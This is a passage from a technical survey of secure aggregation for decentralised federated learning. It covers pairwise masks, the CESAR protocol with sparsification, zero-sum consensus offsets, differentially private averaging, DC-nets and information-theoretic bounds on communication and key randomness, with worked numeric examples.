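If two such clients are not connected, Biswas and colleagues let their common neighbour relay the messages, which doubles the number sent. The mask is meant to hide the updates from that same neighbour, so the two clients must encrypt what it relays. The neighbour could still defeat the encryption if it can pose as each client to the other.

### What masking cost in DecentralizePy

Dhasade and colleagues included secure aggregation in DecentralizePy, the framework they used to compare topologies. They ran 48 clients for 10,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, with and without masks, and repeated each run five times. Masking added about 3 per cent to the traffic, mostly seeds for the pseudorandom generator. Accuracy with masking was similar on CelebA but about 3 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10.

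Masks that cancel exactly should not affect accuracy. Dhasade and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to their use of floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With seven digits, adding the mask 8,192.5 to the parameter 0.1234567 gives 8,192.623, and subtracting the mask leaves 0.123. Larger masks erase more of the parameter's digits.

Floating-point masks also protect updates less well. The masked values don't wrap round, so a very large message is again evidence of a large update. Biswas and colleagues later avoided most of the accuracy loss by keeping six decimal places of each parameter and converting the result to an integer before masking. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of that of unmasked training.

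### Why sending part of the model conflicts with masking

Three per cent adds little to the total communication, which is large because the clients still send complete models. Many decentralised systems reduce communication by sparsification, sending only some of the parameters in each round. In random subsampling, a client picks each parameter with the same probability, α. In TopK, it picks the fraction α of parameters with the largest magnitudes. TopK sends the parameters that matter most but may never share some of the others, while random subsampling can omit important ones in any given round.

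Each client chooses separately which parameters to send. If client 1 sends parameter 4 and client 2 doesn't, the receiver's sum includes only client 1's half of the mask they share for that parameter. The uncancelled half is a random number between 0 and R − 1, which makes the sum useless at that position.

If all the clients agreed on the same positions beforehand, none could choose the ones that matter in its own model. Biswas and colleagues describe an earlier federated design that masks every position chosen by any participating client, but it relies on a server. Their own protocol, CESAR (communication-efficient secure aggregation), masks only the positions that two clients both chose. They present it as the first secure aggregation protocol for decentralised learning with sparsification.

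### CESAR step by step

Suppose that clients 1, 2 and 3 are the neighbours of one receiver. One round of CESAR then runs as follows:

1. Each client trains and chooses the positions it would like to send. Client 1 chooses {1, 2, 4}, client 2 chooses {1, 2} and client 3 chooses {1, 3}.
2. Each client sends its list of positions and a fresh random seed to every client with which it has a neighbour in common. Biswas and colleagues call this the prestep.
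3. Each pair derives a mask for the positions that both have chosen. Clients 1 and 2 get a mask for positions 1 and 2. Clients 1 and 3 get one for position 1, and so do clients 2 and 3.
4. For each receiver, a client adds all the masks that it shares with that receiver's other neighbours. It drops any position that has no mask and sends the rest. Client 1 drops position 4, and client 3 drops position 3.
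5. The receiver adds the messages, the masks cancel, and it averages the result with its own model.

Each pair of clients derives its masks from two seeds, one from each client. Both clients expand both seeds into random numbers, and each subtracts the other's numbers from its own. The resulting masks are opposite, since a − b is the negative of b − a. Two clients with several common neighbours use the same mask for all of them, so the prestep does not grow with each shared neighbour.

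With invented values for the parameters, and the masks s₁₂ = 45, s₁₃ = 81 and s₂₃ = 64 at position 1 and s₁₂ = 55 at position 2, the receiver sees this:

| Position | Client 1 sends | Client 2 sends | Client 3 sends | Receiver's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 + 45 + 81, wraps to 38 | 25 − 45 + 64 = 44 | 40 − 81 − 64, wraps to 95 | 77 = 12 + 25 + 40 |
| 2 | 30 + 55 = 85 | 8 − 55, wraps to 53 | nothing | 38 = 30 + 8 |
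| 3 | nothing | nothing | dropped | none |
| 4 | dropped | nothing | nothing | none |

The receiver keeps its own value wherever nothing arrives. Anything that does arrive comes from at least two clients, so the receiver never gets one client's value alone.

Biswas and colleagues prove that an honest-but-curious client can't infer the exact value of any parameter that its neighbours send. The proof doesn't cover the lists of positions, which a client reveals to all its neighbours' neighbours in the prestep and, in shortened form, to the receiver. Random subsampling picks the positions by chance, so the lists carry no information, but with TopK they depend on the model and so, indirectly, on the client's data. In the keyboard model described earlier, the positions of the non-zero gradients alone reveal which words a person typed.

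CESAR also can't work with sparsification methods that carry information between rounds, for example to make up later for what a client left out. These methods require every neighbour to receive the same selection, but CESAR omits different positions for different receivers. CESAR has no procedure for clients that drop out.

### How much of the model gets through

Dropping unmatched positions means that clients send less than they selected. For random subsampling, the expected share is easy to calculate. Let δ be the receiver's degree. A client selects a given position with probability α. It sends the position only if at least one of the receiver's other δ − 1 neighbours has selected it too. The probability that none of them has is (1 − α)^(δ − 1), so the expected share of the model that the client sends is

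β = α · (1 − (1 − α)^(δ − 1)).

If every client selects 10 per cent of the model and the receiver has three neighbours, each client sends 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.019, or 1.9 per cent, of the model and discards about four fifths of its selection. If the receiver has six neighbours, each client sends 4.1 per cent.

Clients therefore have to select more than they intend to send. To send 30 per cent, the target Biswas and colleagues set, clients must select 43.83 per cent at degree 3, since 0.4383 × (1 − 0.5617²) = 0.300, and 34.22 per cent at degree 6. For a target of 50 per cent, the figures are 59.70 and 51.39 per cent. The loss is greatest when selections and neighbourhoods are small, which is also when sparsification saves the most traffic.

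TopK violates the formula's assumption because clients that train similar models tend to choose similar positions. The measured shares were still close to the prediction, at 31.02 and 50.48 per cent for degree 3 and 30.13 and 49.67 per cent for degree 6.

The formula assumes that one mask per position is enough, which is true only without collusion. Suppose the receiver in the example colludes with client 2. Client 1's value at position 2 has a single mask, which client 2 knows, so together they can read the value. At position 1, the mask shared with client 3 still protects client 1. CESAR therefore has a setting, the masking requirement s, for the minimum number of masks a position must have before a client may send it. With s = 2, clients 1 and 2 would drop position 2.

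Each pair of neighbours that select the same position shares a mask for it, so all the neighbours that select it have the same number of masks there. As long as all honest neighbours of a receiver require the same minimum number of masks, s, either all those that selected the position send it or none does, and no mask is left uncancelled. Biswas and colleagues prove that setting s to k protects honest clients against k colluding clients anywhere in the network, and in their simulations a somewhat lower s was usually enough.

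The price is a smaller share of the model. For general s, the expected share is the sum, over every i from s to δ − 1, of

C(δ − 1, i) · α^(i + 1) · (1 − α)^(δ − 1 − i),

where C(δ − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i clients from δ − 1. At degree 3, raising s from 1 to 2 cuts the share from 30 to 8.4 per cent if clients still select 43.83 per cent. To send 30 per cent again they would have to select 67 per cent, and s can't go above 2 because there are only two other neighbours to share masks with. At degree 6, with clients selecting 34.22 per cent, the same change cuts the share from 30 to 19 per cent. Protection against collusion is thus much cheaper in denser networks. All of the accuracy and traffic results below are for s = 1, which protects against no collusion at all.

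### Accuracy and traffic

Biswas and colleagues compared CESAR with D-PSGD on CIFAR-10, CelebA and MovieLens, a set of film ratings. They used 48 clients in random regular graphs and averaged five runs with different random seeds. D-PSGD used the same kind of sparsification and sent the same share of the model, so the comparison isolates the cost of masking. On CIFAR-10, with about 30 per cent of the parameters sent, the results were:

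| Selection method and data | Degree | Accuracy, CESAR | Accuracy, D-PSGD | Traffic per client, CESAR | Traffic per client, D-PSGD | Extra traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsampling, uneven data | 3 | 48.64% | 49.06% | 4.34 GB | 3.92 GB | 11% |
| Random subsampling, uneven data | 6 | 50.24% | 50.38% | 8.69 GB | 7.85 GB | 11% |
| TopK, evenly mixed data | 3 | 71.88% | 71.58% | 5.22 GB | 4.41 GB | 18% |
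| TopK, evenly mixed data | 6 | 72.42% | 72.40% | 11.56 GB | 8.58 GB | 35% |

"Uneven" means that each client held at most four of the ten classes of picture. Biswas and colleagues left out TopK with uneven data because earlier work had found that it does badly there. The table therefore can't be used to compare the accuracy of the two selection methods, and its TopK rows are less relevant to real clients, whose data usually differ.

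When clients sent half of the parameters instead of 30 per cent, the extra traffic fell to about 7 per cent for random subsampling. For TopK, it was 12 per cent at degree 3 and 25 per cent at degree 6. Overall, the extra traffic ranged from 7 to 11 per cent for random subsampling and from 12 to 35 per cent for TopK.

CESAR has little effect on accuracy. With random subsampling, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.46 points, which Biswas and colleagues suspect comes from rounding the parameters to six decimal places. With TopK, it raised accuracy by up to 0.3 points, though by 0.03 points or less at degree 6. They suggest the gain may occur because every parameter arrives from at least two neighbours, but they didn't test this.

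The difference in traffic comes from the lists of positions. With random subsampling, a client doesn't have to send its list in the prestep, because the other clients can reproduce the random choice from a short seed. It still has to list the positions that remain after the matching, which accounts for most of the extra traffic. With TopK, the other clients can't reproduce the choice, so the client sends its full list to every neighbour of a neighbour. In a regular graph of degree δ, a client can have up to δ(δ − 1) such neighbours, or 30 at degree 6.

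Biswas and colleagues ran TopK with 96 clients, each selecting 40 per cent of the model, and measured the traffic of the prestep alone. It was 0.63 GB per client at degree 3, 2.77 GB at degree 6, 5.49 GB at degree 9 and 7.77 GB at degree 12. This growth is slower than quadratic only because the network is too small to keep adding second-degree neighbours at the same rate. At degree 12 a client had about 75 of them, against a theoretical maximum of 132. The traffic per second-degree neighbour hardly changed, at just over 0.1 GB, so in a much larger network the quadratic growth would continue to higher degrees.

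It is less certain that sparsification is worthwhile. In a separate experiment with 256 clients and uneven data, Dhasade and colleagues let clients send 10 per cent of the parameters, chosen either at random or by a more elaborate method called Choco-SGD. Sending complete models reached the same accuracy with significantly less total traffic, because the sparse versions needed many more rounds. The CESAR tests used a fifth as many clients, each sending three to five times as large a share of the parameters, so the finding may not apply there. But masking complete models, which adds a few per cent of overhead, could use less traffic than CESAR when clients have very different data, and it does not reveal which parameters each client selected.

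### Hiding which parameters a client sends

Tang, Zhu and Tang (2026), in *Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning*, designed a scheme that conceals the positions as well as the values. It is for a fully connected network, where every client broadcasts to all the others and they all compute the same total, so the problem of different neighbourhoods doesn't arise. The scheme also works with a central server. Its security is information-theoretic, meaning it would hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

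The scheme hides positions by shuffling them. Before training, each client secretly chooses a random reordering of the model's L positions and a random mask for each position. Suppose the model has four parameters and client 1 wants to send the value 12 at position 2. Its shuffle moves position 2 to position 4, where its mask is 45, so it broadcasts "position 4, value 57". Since every shuffle is equally likely, an observer learns nothing about the true position from the 4.

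The other clients now have to undo a shuffle that they don't know. A shuffle can be written as a table of zeros and ones, in which row 4 of client 1's table is (0, 1, 0, 0), with the one marking the true position. Multiplying that row by the broadcast value and subtracting the masked row gives

57 × (0, 1, 0, 0) − (0, 45, 0, 0) = (0, 12, 0, 0),

which is the value in its proper place. No client may see these rows, but each holds pieces of them, made by a variant of Shamir's secret sharing. Such pieces can be multiplied by a known number and added together without anyone restoring the secret. So each client carries out the calculation on its pieces, adds up the results for all clients and positions, and broadcasts one vector. Enough of these vectors restore the total, and nothing else.

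Tang and colleagues trained ResNet20 on uneven CIFAR-10 data across ten clients, each of which sent 1 per cent of its gradient. They set the scheme to tolerate three colluding clients and to need five surviving clients. Accuracy closely matched that of training without secure aggregation, even when half of the clients dropped out, and was well above that of a scheme that chose the 1 per cent at random.

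Total traffic does not fall to 1 per cent, because the second broadcast is much longer than the first. In it, each client sends a vector of L / (U − T) entries to undo the shuffles, where L is the length of the full gradient, U is the number of clients that must survive and T is the number of colluders tolerated. With U = 5 and T = 3, the vector is half that length, and the two broadcasts total about 0.51 gradients per client. The same two-phase design without sparsification needs about 1.5, so the scheme saves roughly two thirds.

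Most of the communication happens during preparation, when each client sends every other client a piece of each row of its table and a piece of each masked row. That comes to 2L² / (U − T) numbers for each recipient. ResNet20 has about 270,000 parameters, so with the test's settings a client would send some 73 billion numbers to each of the nine others, compared with 270,000 for an unmasked gradient. The clients need new shuffles and masks for every round because, like a one-time pad, they are safe only if used once. Preparing them before training starts moves the traffic to a quieter time but doesn't reduce it.

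CESAR drops a position that only one client has chosen, while the scheme of Tang and colleagues keeps it in the total. Everyone then learns that client's exact value there, though not whose it is. Such positions would be common if each client selected 1 per cent of the model. If ten clients chose independently, a chosen position would have no second contributor 91 per cent of the time. TopK choices overlap more than that, but CESAR at the same setting would still drop most of what the clients selected. By its formula, an expected 0.08 per cent of the model would remain.

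Tang and colleagues acknowledge the overhead of the preparation and suggest replacing the shared tables with short seeds, as other protocols do for masks. The scheme would then be secure only against attackers with limited computing power. They leave the construction to future work.

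## Can a whole network agree on one average without exposing anyone's value?

CESAR and the other neighbourhood schemes mask an update separately for every receiver, because each receiver needs a different sum. If every client needs the same average over the whole network, each can mask its value just once. The masks then have to cancel only in the network's total, which the clients can compute by ordinary averaging with their neighbours, without further protection.

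### Offsets that sum to zero

Gupta, Katz and Chopra (2018), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy in Distributed Average Consensus*, give this method a full proof. They had published it in 2017 with weaker guarantees, and Abbe, Khandani and Lo had proposed it in 2012 for networks in which every client has a link to every other. It works on whole numbers and has four steps:

1. Each client sends every neighbour a random number between 0 and p − 1 over a private link. All arithmetic wraps round at p, which must be larger than any possible sum of the clients' values.
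2. Each client adds up the numbers it received and subtracts the numbers it sent. If rᵢⱼ is the number that client i sent to client j, client i's offset is aᵢ = Σⱼ (rⱼᵢ − rᵢⱼ), modulo p.
3. Each client adds the offset to its value. The result is its masked value.
4. The clients average their masked values in the open until they reach consensus. Each then multiplies the average by the number of clients, wraps the result at p, and divides by the number of clients.

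As in the server protocol, whatever one client adds, another subtracts, so the offsets sum to zero. Suppose four clients form a ring, so client 1's neighbours are clients 2 and 4. Each client's value is between 0 and 9, and p = 40.

| Client | Value | Numbers received | Numbers sent | Offset | Masked value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 31 + 26 | 14 + 12 | 31 | 36 |
| 2 | 9 | 14 + 22 | 31 + 7 | −2, wraps to 38 | 47, wraps to 7 |
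| 3 | 2 | 7 + 18 | 22 + 35 | −32, wraps to 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 35 + 12 | 18 + 26 | 3 | 11 |
| Sum | 24 | 165 | 165 | 80, wraps to 0 | 64, wraps to 24 |

The masked values average 16. Four times 16 is 64, which wraps to 24, and a quarter of that is 6, the true average.

The clients can't stop averaging early. After one step, client 1 holds (36 + 7 + 11) / 3 = 18, from which it would calculate 4 × 18 = 72, then 32, then an average of 8. After four steps it holds 16.25, which is still too far off because 4 × 16.25 = 65. All four clients are close enough to 16 to round to 64 only after the fifth step. In plain D-PSGD, a single averaging step gives a usable result.

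Masks between direct neighbours are useless for neighbourhood sums, but they work here because a client with several neighbours shares a separate secret with each. Client 2 knows that 31 − 14 = 17 of client 1's offset came from their own exchange, but it doesn't know what client 4 contributed. Clients therefore need no contact with their neighbours' neighbours. Each has to know only its own neighbours, the total number of clients and the largest value any client may hold.

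### When colluders can cut the network

Suppose that clients 2 and 4 in the example collude. They are client 1's only neighbours, so together they know every number that it sent or received. They calculate its offset, 31, and subtract it from its masked value, 36, to get its value, 5. They can do the same to client 3.

If clients 2 and 3 collude instead, clients 1 and 4 still share a link whose numbers nobody else knows. The colluders can remove their own contributions, which leaves 19 for client 1 and 34 for client 4. These add up to 53, which wraps to 13, the sum of client 1's and client 4's values. The colluders could already find that sum by subtracting their own values, 9 and 2, from the total of 24.

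Privacy depends on how the clients are connected. A vertex cut is a set of clients whose removal disconnects the rest of the network. Gupta and colleagues prove that colluding honest-but-curious clients learn nothing about the honest clients' values except their sum, provided that the colluders are not a vertex cut. The proof holds for attackers with unlimited computing power. To withstand any t colluders, the network must be (t + 1)-connected, meaning that removing any t clients leaves it connected. A ring is 2-connected, so it withstands any single curious client but not every colluding pair.

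The reason is that changes to the unknown numbers on a path between two honest clients can offset any shift of value between them. If client 1 held 6 instead of 5 and client 4 held 7 instead of 8, changing a number on their link by 1 would produce the same masked values, so the colluders cannot tell the two cases apart. Without such a path, nothing can offset the shift. A link between clients 1 and 3 would therefore have protected them from clients 2 and 4, who would have learned only that the two values sum to 7.

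When the colluders do form a cut, they learn one sum per connected group of honest clients. In Gupta and colleagues' example, three colluders split seven others into groups of four, two and one, which exposes the value of the client left alone. The paper also describes the condition as every honest client having an honest neighbour, but this is weaker than requiring that the colluders not form a cut. In a ring of six with two colluders at opposite positions, every honest client has an honest neighbour, but the colluders still learn the sum of each remaining pair.

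The proof assumes the worst case for the open averaging, in which everybody sees everybody's masked value. It therefore also covers the attack by El Mrini and colleagues, whose equations would yield only the masked values. The links must be private while the clients exchange random numbers, because anyone who could read or alter those numbers would defeat the scheme.

### Real numbers and offsets that stay the same

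Model parameters are decimal fractions rather than integers. *Statistical Privacy in Distributed Average Consensus on Bounded Real Inputs* (Gupta, Katz and Chopra, 2019) adapts the protocol by scaling all values so that their sum is less than 1, drawing the random numbers between 0 and 1, and keeping only the fractional part of every result. Keeping the fractional part is the same wrapping with p = 1. The clients don't need to exchange their numbers at the same time. Each tells the network when it has finished, and the averaging starts once everyone has.

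*Privacy-Preserving Dynamic Average Consensus by Masking Reference Signals* (Maithripala and Lin, 2026) applies the same offsets to networks that track the average of changing values, such as the charge of batteries on a grid. The clients exchange random numbers over encrypted links once, and repeat the exchange only if the topology changes. The averaging converges as fast as it would without the offsets, because they change the starting values but not the graph.

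Such fixed offsets would be dangerous in training, because an observer can subtract one masked value from the next to cancel the offset and see the change. Maithripala and Lin prove only that an attacker can't determine a client's values uniquely, a guarantee that still holds if the attacker knows them up to a constant. In D-PSGD, the change between two rounds reveals the gradient. Clients therefore need new offsets in every round, which they can derive from shared seeds.

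### Adding noise that does not cancel

Sabater, Bellet and Ramon (2020), in *An Accurate, Scalable and Verifiable Protocol for Federated Differentially Private Averaging*, use two kinds of noise. Their protocol, GOPA, has each pair of partners draw a random number from a normal distribution, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Each client u also adds independent noise ηᵤ, which never cancels, and publishes

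x̂ᵤ = xᵤ + (sum of Δᵤᵥ over its partners v) + ηᵤ, where Δᵥᵤ = −Δᵤᵥ.

The clients can then average the published values among themselves or send them to an untrusted aggregator. The independent noise limits what the final average may reveal by providing differential privacy, which guarantees that replacing one client's value barely changes the probability of anything an observer might see.

Because the cancelling noise helps hide each value, clients need to add little independent noise. In an example with 10,000 clients, values between 0 and 1 and a strict privacy setting (ε = 0.1), the formulas of Sabater and colleagues require each client to add independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6, which leaves an error of about 0.006 in the average. Without the cancelling noise, each client would need much more independent noise, and the error would be about 0.6, too large for the average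 to be useful.

As with the integer offsets, the honest clients must remain connected once the colluders and dropouts are removed. But normally distributed noise doesn't wrap round, so it has to be large enough to hide a value, and how large depends on who exchanges it with whom. Sabater and colleagues calculated the standard deviation needed in that example, for a network where everyone is honest and stays online and for one where only half do:

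| Partners | All clients honest | Half of them honest |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Random: each client picks 20 others (40 if half are honest) | 34.7 | 28.4 |
| Worst connected network, a line | 9,655 | 6,115 |

When clients are connected in a line, the noise on a few links has to hide a difference that the proof spreads over thousands of clients. Choosing partners at random avoids most of this problem, and the number of partners each client needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of clients. The cancelling noise disappears from the total, so its size doesn't reduce accuracy unless clients drop out.

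Sabater and colleagues tested GOPA by training a simple classifier on housing data. Each of 10,000 clients held one or two records, and the noise allowed for half of them being dishonest or absent. Test accuracy nearly matched that of a trusted aggregator that adds the noise itself. When clients hid their values without partners, the model learned nothing useful. The model was small, and the experiment used federated training rather than averaging over a sparse network.

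GOPA also lets outsiders check the arithmetic. Each client publishes commitments to its value and its noise, which fix these numbers without revealing them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement while revealing nothing else, show that the value is in the permitted range and that the independent noise has the right distribution. Anyone can check from the commitments that the paired noise cancels. The proofs can't show that a client reported its true value.

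Five years later, Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon (2025), in *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation*, did away with partners. In their protocol, IncA, each client feeds its value into the averaging in portions and adds noise that it removes itself one step later. A client with the value 12 and three averaging steps could use the noise terms 20, −7 and 15 and inject these four numbers:

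- at the start, 3 + 20 = 23
- in the first step, 3 − 20 − 7 = −24
- in the second, 3 + 7 + 15 = 25
- in the third, 3 − 15 = −12

They add up to 12. (The client also adds a little permanent noise, as in GOPA.) After these steps the clients' results are safe to average in the open. The client needs a new noise term in each step because every message an attacker sees gives it a linear equation, and with too few unknowns the attacker could solve for the value. Protection depends on the attacker missing enough messages. Sabater and colleagues prove that the method can fail if clients always keep the same neighbours and the attacker continually observes at least two honest clients. This makes it unsuitable for D-PSGD on a fixed topology, where any neighbour can watch for the whole run.

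### DC-nets and secret sharing

Pairwise masks that cancel are older than federated learning. David Chaum introduced them for the dining cryptographers problem, in which a member of a group wants to broadcast a message without revealing who sent it. In his system, called a DC-net, every pair of members shares a key that works like a pairwise mask. Each member broadcasts the sum of its keys, and the sender adds the message to its sum. The keys cancel in the total, which leaves the message without showing who sent it. If every member adds a number, the total is the sum of those numbers.

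One protocol for decentralised federated learning combines a DC-net with secret sharing. It assumes honest-but-curious clients and a link between every two of them. Each client cuts its model into batches of k parameters and uses the parameters of a batch as the coefficients of a polynomial. For example, with k = 2, three clients with the parameters (3, 4), (5, 1) and (2, 6) get the polynomials 3 + 4x, 5 + x and 2 + 6x. The protocol then has two phases:

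1. Each client sends every other client the value of its polynomial at that client's point, masked with the DC-net keys. Client 1's point is x = 1, where the three values are 7, 6 and 8. When client 1 adds them, the masks cancel and it gets 21.
2. Each client broadcasts its total. The totals at the points 1, 2 and 3 are 21, 32 and 43. Any two of them fix the line 10 + 11x, whose coefficients are the sums of the clients' parameters.

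The masks are essential because every coefficient here is a parameter, whereas ordinary secret sharing hides a secret behind random coefficients. If client 1 received an unmasked 7, it would learn that its sender's two parameters add up to 7, and k unmasked values would reveal the whole batch.

Batching saves a lot of traffic. If ten clients sent complete masked models to one another, each would send nine models. With batches of ten parameters, each client sends nine tenths of a model in each of the two phases, or 1.8 models in total. However, restoring the result then takes all ten totals, so a single missing client blocks it. Smaller batches need fewer totals but generate more traffic.

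The protocol was tested only with small networks on MNIST, where it performed about as well as ordinary federated averaging. The tests were simulated on one computer, without delays or lost messages. A DC-net also slows down with many participants.

### How many averaging steps a round needs

In a fully connected network, a single exchange gives every client the total. In any other network, the clients need several steps, and the number depends on the topology. The averaging weights form a matrix with one row and one column per client. Its largest eigenvalue is 1, and each step multiplies the remaining differences between clients by at most |λ₂|, the second largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The squared error therefore falls exponentially with the number of steps, according to *Unveiling the Power of Multiple Gossip Steps* (2025). *Decentralized Stochastic Optimization and Gossip Algorithms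 with Compressed Communication* (2019) calls 1 − |λ₂| the spectral gap.

The gap closes quickly as a sparse network grows. *Distributed and Stochastic Optimization Methods with Gradient Compression and Local Steps* (2021) gives its inverse as proportional to n² for a ring of n clients and to n for a torus, while it stays constant for a fully connected network. For 100 clients that take plain averages, the eigenvalues give these figures:

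| Topology | Neighbours per client | Steps to shrink differences 1,000 times | Models each client sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | about 5,250 | about 10,500 |
| Torus | 4 | 87 | 348 |
| Ring with links to the 25 nearest clients on each side | 50 | 15 | 750 |
| Fully connected | 99 | 1 | 99 |

Offsets that wrap round need even more steps. With 100 clients and 16-bit parameters, p is about 6.6 million, and each client must compute the average to within 1/200 to round correctly. The differences must therefore shrink by a factor of about a billion, which takes three times as many steps as in the table.

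Repeated averaging is thus a poor way to finish the protocol on a ring. The masked values are safe to publish, so clients can pass them on instead, which Gupta and colleagues also allow. In a ring of 100 clients, every masked value then reaches everyone within 50 steps, and each client sends about 99 models, compared with two in D-PSGD with masked neighbourhood sums.

In return, each client learns much less about any other. In the ring, a neighbourhood sum covers only two clients. Under the assumptions of Ji and colleagues, it reveals 0.5 bits about each number in either neighbour's gradient, while a sum over the whole network reveals about 0.007 bits about each number in anyone's. Privacy is the main reason to average this much, because the gain in accuracy is small. In *Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning* (2021), 32 clients in a ring trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Averaging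 repeatedly during the first phase of training, until the models were close, raised accuracy from 91.8 to 92.9 per cent, about the same as centralised training.

Some designs try to keep the single averaging step. In DECOR, the method of *The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning* (2024), neighbours add cancelling noise to their gradients in every round of D-PSGD and then average once. In the ring of four, the noise that client 1 shares with clients 2 and 4 cancels in client 1's average. The noise that clients 2 and 4 share with client 3 stays in the average and enters the model, because client 1 receives nothing from client 3. *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise* (2025) identifies sparse networks as DECOR's weak point, since only neighbours share noise. The paper instead fits the noise of all clients to the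 topology and the averaging weights.

On a ring, two adjacent colluders can expose the clients on both sides of them if the network uses neighbourhood sums, but learn only the total of all the others if it uses zero-sum offsets. Zero-sum offsets still expose a client whose two neighbours collude. However, clients can exchange random numbers over different links from the ones they use for averaging. If any two clients can connect, as Biswas and colleagues assume, each can choose random partners for its offsets, as in GOPA, and colluders would then have to include all of a client's partners to isolate it.

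## How much communication and secret randomness does masking need at least?

In a large ring, a client that shares only pairwise keys has to send two masked copies of its update to obtain neighbourhood sums. Zero-sum offsets need only one mask per update, but the clients must then exchange many more messages. Since 2025, information theorists have been calculating the minimum communication and secret randomness that masking requires. Most of this work comes from one group, led by Xiang Zhang and Giuseppe Caire in Berlin and Zhou Li in Guangxi. They prove a lower limit that holds for every scheme, then construct a scheme that reaches it.

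### What the proofs count

In Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience*, K clients each hold an update of L symbols. A symbol is a whole number between 0 and q − 1, and the arithmetic wraps round at q. Each client broadcasts one message, and all of them want the sum. Client k may collude with up to T others. The protocol is secure if

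Client k and its colluders learn nothing about the other clients' updates from the messages client k receives, beyond what they can infer from the sum and their own updates and keys: I(messages client k receives ; the other clients' updates | the sum, and the updates and keys of client k and its colluders) = 0.

I is the mutual information, which Ji and colleagues used to measure leakage, and everything after the bar is treated as already known. The condition therefore means that the colluders learn nothing new from the messages. It has to hold for every client and every choice of colluders. Anything that can be inferred from the sum alone does not count as a leak, because the sum comes after the bar.

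A mask expanded from a short seed cannot meet this condition, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed. The keys have to work like a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message that nobody uses twice. The proofs count such keys, and the messages, in three rates:

- The message rate, R_X = L_X / L, is the length of one client's broadcast divided by the length of its update.
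- The individual key rate, R_Z = L_Z / L, is the length of the key that one client holds, divided in the same way.
- The total key rate, R_ZΣ = L_ZΣ / L, counts the independent random symbols from which all the clients' keys derive.

The total secret randomness can be smaller than the combined size of the individual keys. If three keys must sum to zero, the third follows from the other two, so only two need to be chosen at random.

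### When every client hears every other

For a fully connected network of at least three clients, Zhang and colleagues prove that the minimum rates are 1, 1 and K − 1, and that a single scheme reaches all three. It relies on a key dealer, a trusted party that creates the keys and hands them to the clients. The dealer draws K − 1 random symbols for each position in the update, gives one to each of the first K − 1 clients, and gives the last client the negative of their sum. Each client adds its key to its update and broadcasts the result. With three clients and arithmetic that wraps at 100:

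| Client | Update | Key | Message | Other two messages + own key | Sum obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 45 | 57 | 11 + 99 + 45 = 155 | 55 = 30 + 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 81 | 111, wraps to 11 | 57 + 99 + 81 = 237 | 37 = 12 + 25 |
| 3 | 25 | −126, wraps to 74 | 99 | 57 + 11 + 74 = 142 | 42 = 12 + 30 |

Each key, such as client 1's 45, hides its client's update from the others and is also the exact amount needed to cancel the combined masks in the other two messages.

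Only client k has its update, so its message must carry all of it, which makes the message rate at least 1. By Claude Shannon's theorem on the one-time pad, a key must be at least as long as what it hides, so the individual key rate is also at least 1. The total randomness across all keys must be at least K − 1 symbols. Each client receives K − 1 symbols and may learn only their sum, so K − 2 symbols of randomness that it doesn't have must hide the rest, and its own key adds one more.

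Zhao and Sun proved in *Secure Summation* (2022) that K clients with a server need the same three rates, 1, 1 and K − 1. By this measure, masking needs no more communication or secret randomness without a server than with one, provided that every client can broadcast to all the others and a trusted party distributes the keys.

Without a dealer, the clients can agree on keys among themselves. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Capacity of Collusion-Resilient Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Groupwise Keys*, calculated the price for keys that every group of G clients shares, where G = 2 gives pairwise keys. The message rate stays at 1, but each group's key needs at least

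(K − T − 2) / C(K − T − 1, G)

symbols per symbol of the update, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. The numerator is the randomness that must remain once the attacker and its T colluders have removed every key they know. The denominator is the number of keys that only the remaining clients hold. For ten clients, the rates compare as follows:

| Ten fully connected clients | Message | Individual key | Total key |
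|---|---|---|---|
| Server scheme run ten times, each client once as the server | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| Keys from a dealer, up to seven colluders | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Pairwise keys, no colluders | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Pairwise keys, up to seven colluders | 1 | 9 | 45 |

With a dealer, protection against collusion requires no extra randomness. With pairwise keys, it more than quadruples the randomness, because a pairwise key is useless as soon as one of its two holders colludes. Larger groups require longer individual keys, and the scheme becomes impossible once the group size G reaches K − T. Among ten clients, groups of three can therefore withstand six colluders, while pairs can withstand seven. In practical protocols, which use short seeds, the extra randomness adds computing time but hardly any traffic.

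### Where the missing colluder goes

The server scheme tolerates K − 2 colluding clients and the decentralised one only K − 3. The difference comes from how the two models count colluders. With a server, T is the number of clients that help the server. Without one, the party that collects the messages is itself a client, and T counts only its helpers. With ten clients, the server scheme is secure against a server helped by eight clients, and the decentralised scheme is secure against one client helped by seven others. In both cases eight clients are dishonest and two are honest.

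At least two clients must be honest, because colluders can recover a lone honest client's update by subtracting their own updates from the sum. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks*, point out that the masks still satisfy the formal condition with only one honest client, although there is nothing left to protect.

The K − 3 limit assumes that any clients may collude and that every update needs protection. *Optimal Key Rates for Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion* (Li, Zhang and Caire, 2025) lets the designer list which groups might collude and which updates need protection. The message rate stays at 1. The total key rate depends on these lists and never exceeds K − 1, though finding it requires solving a linear program in some cases.

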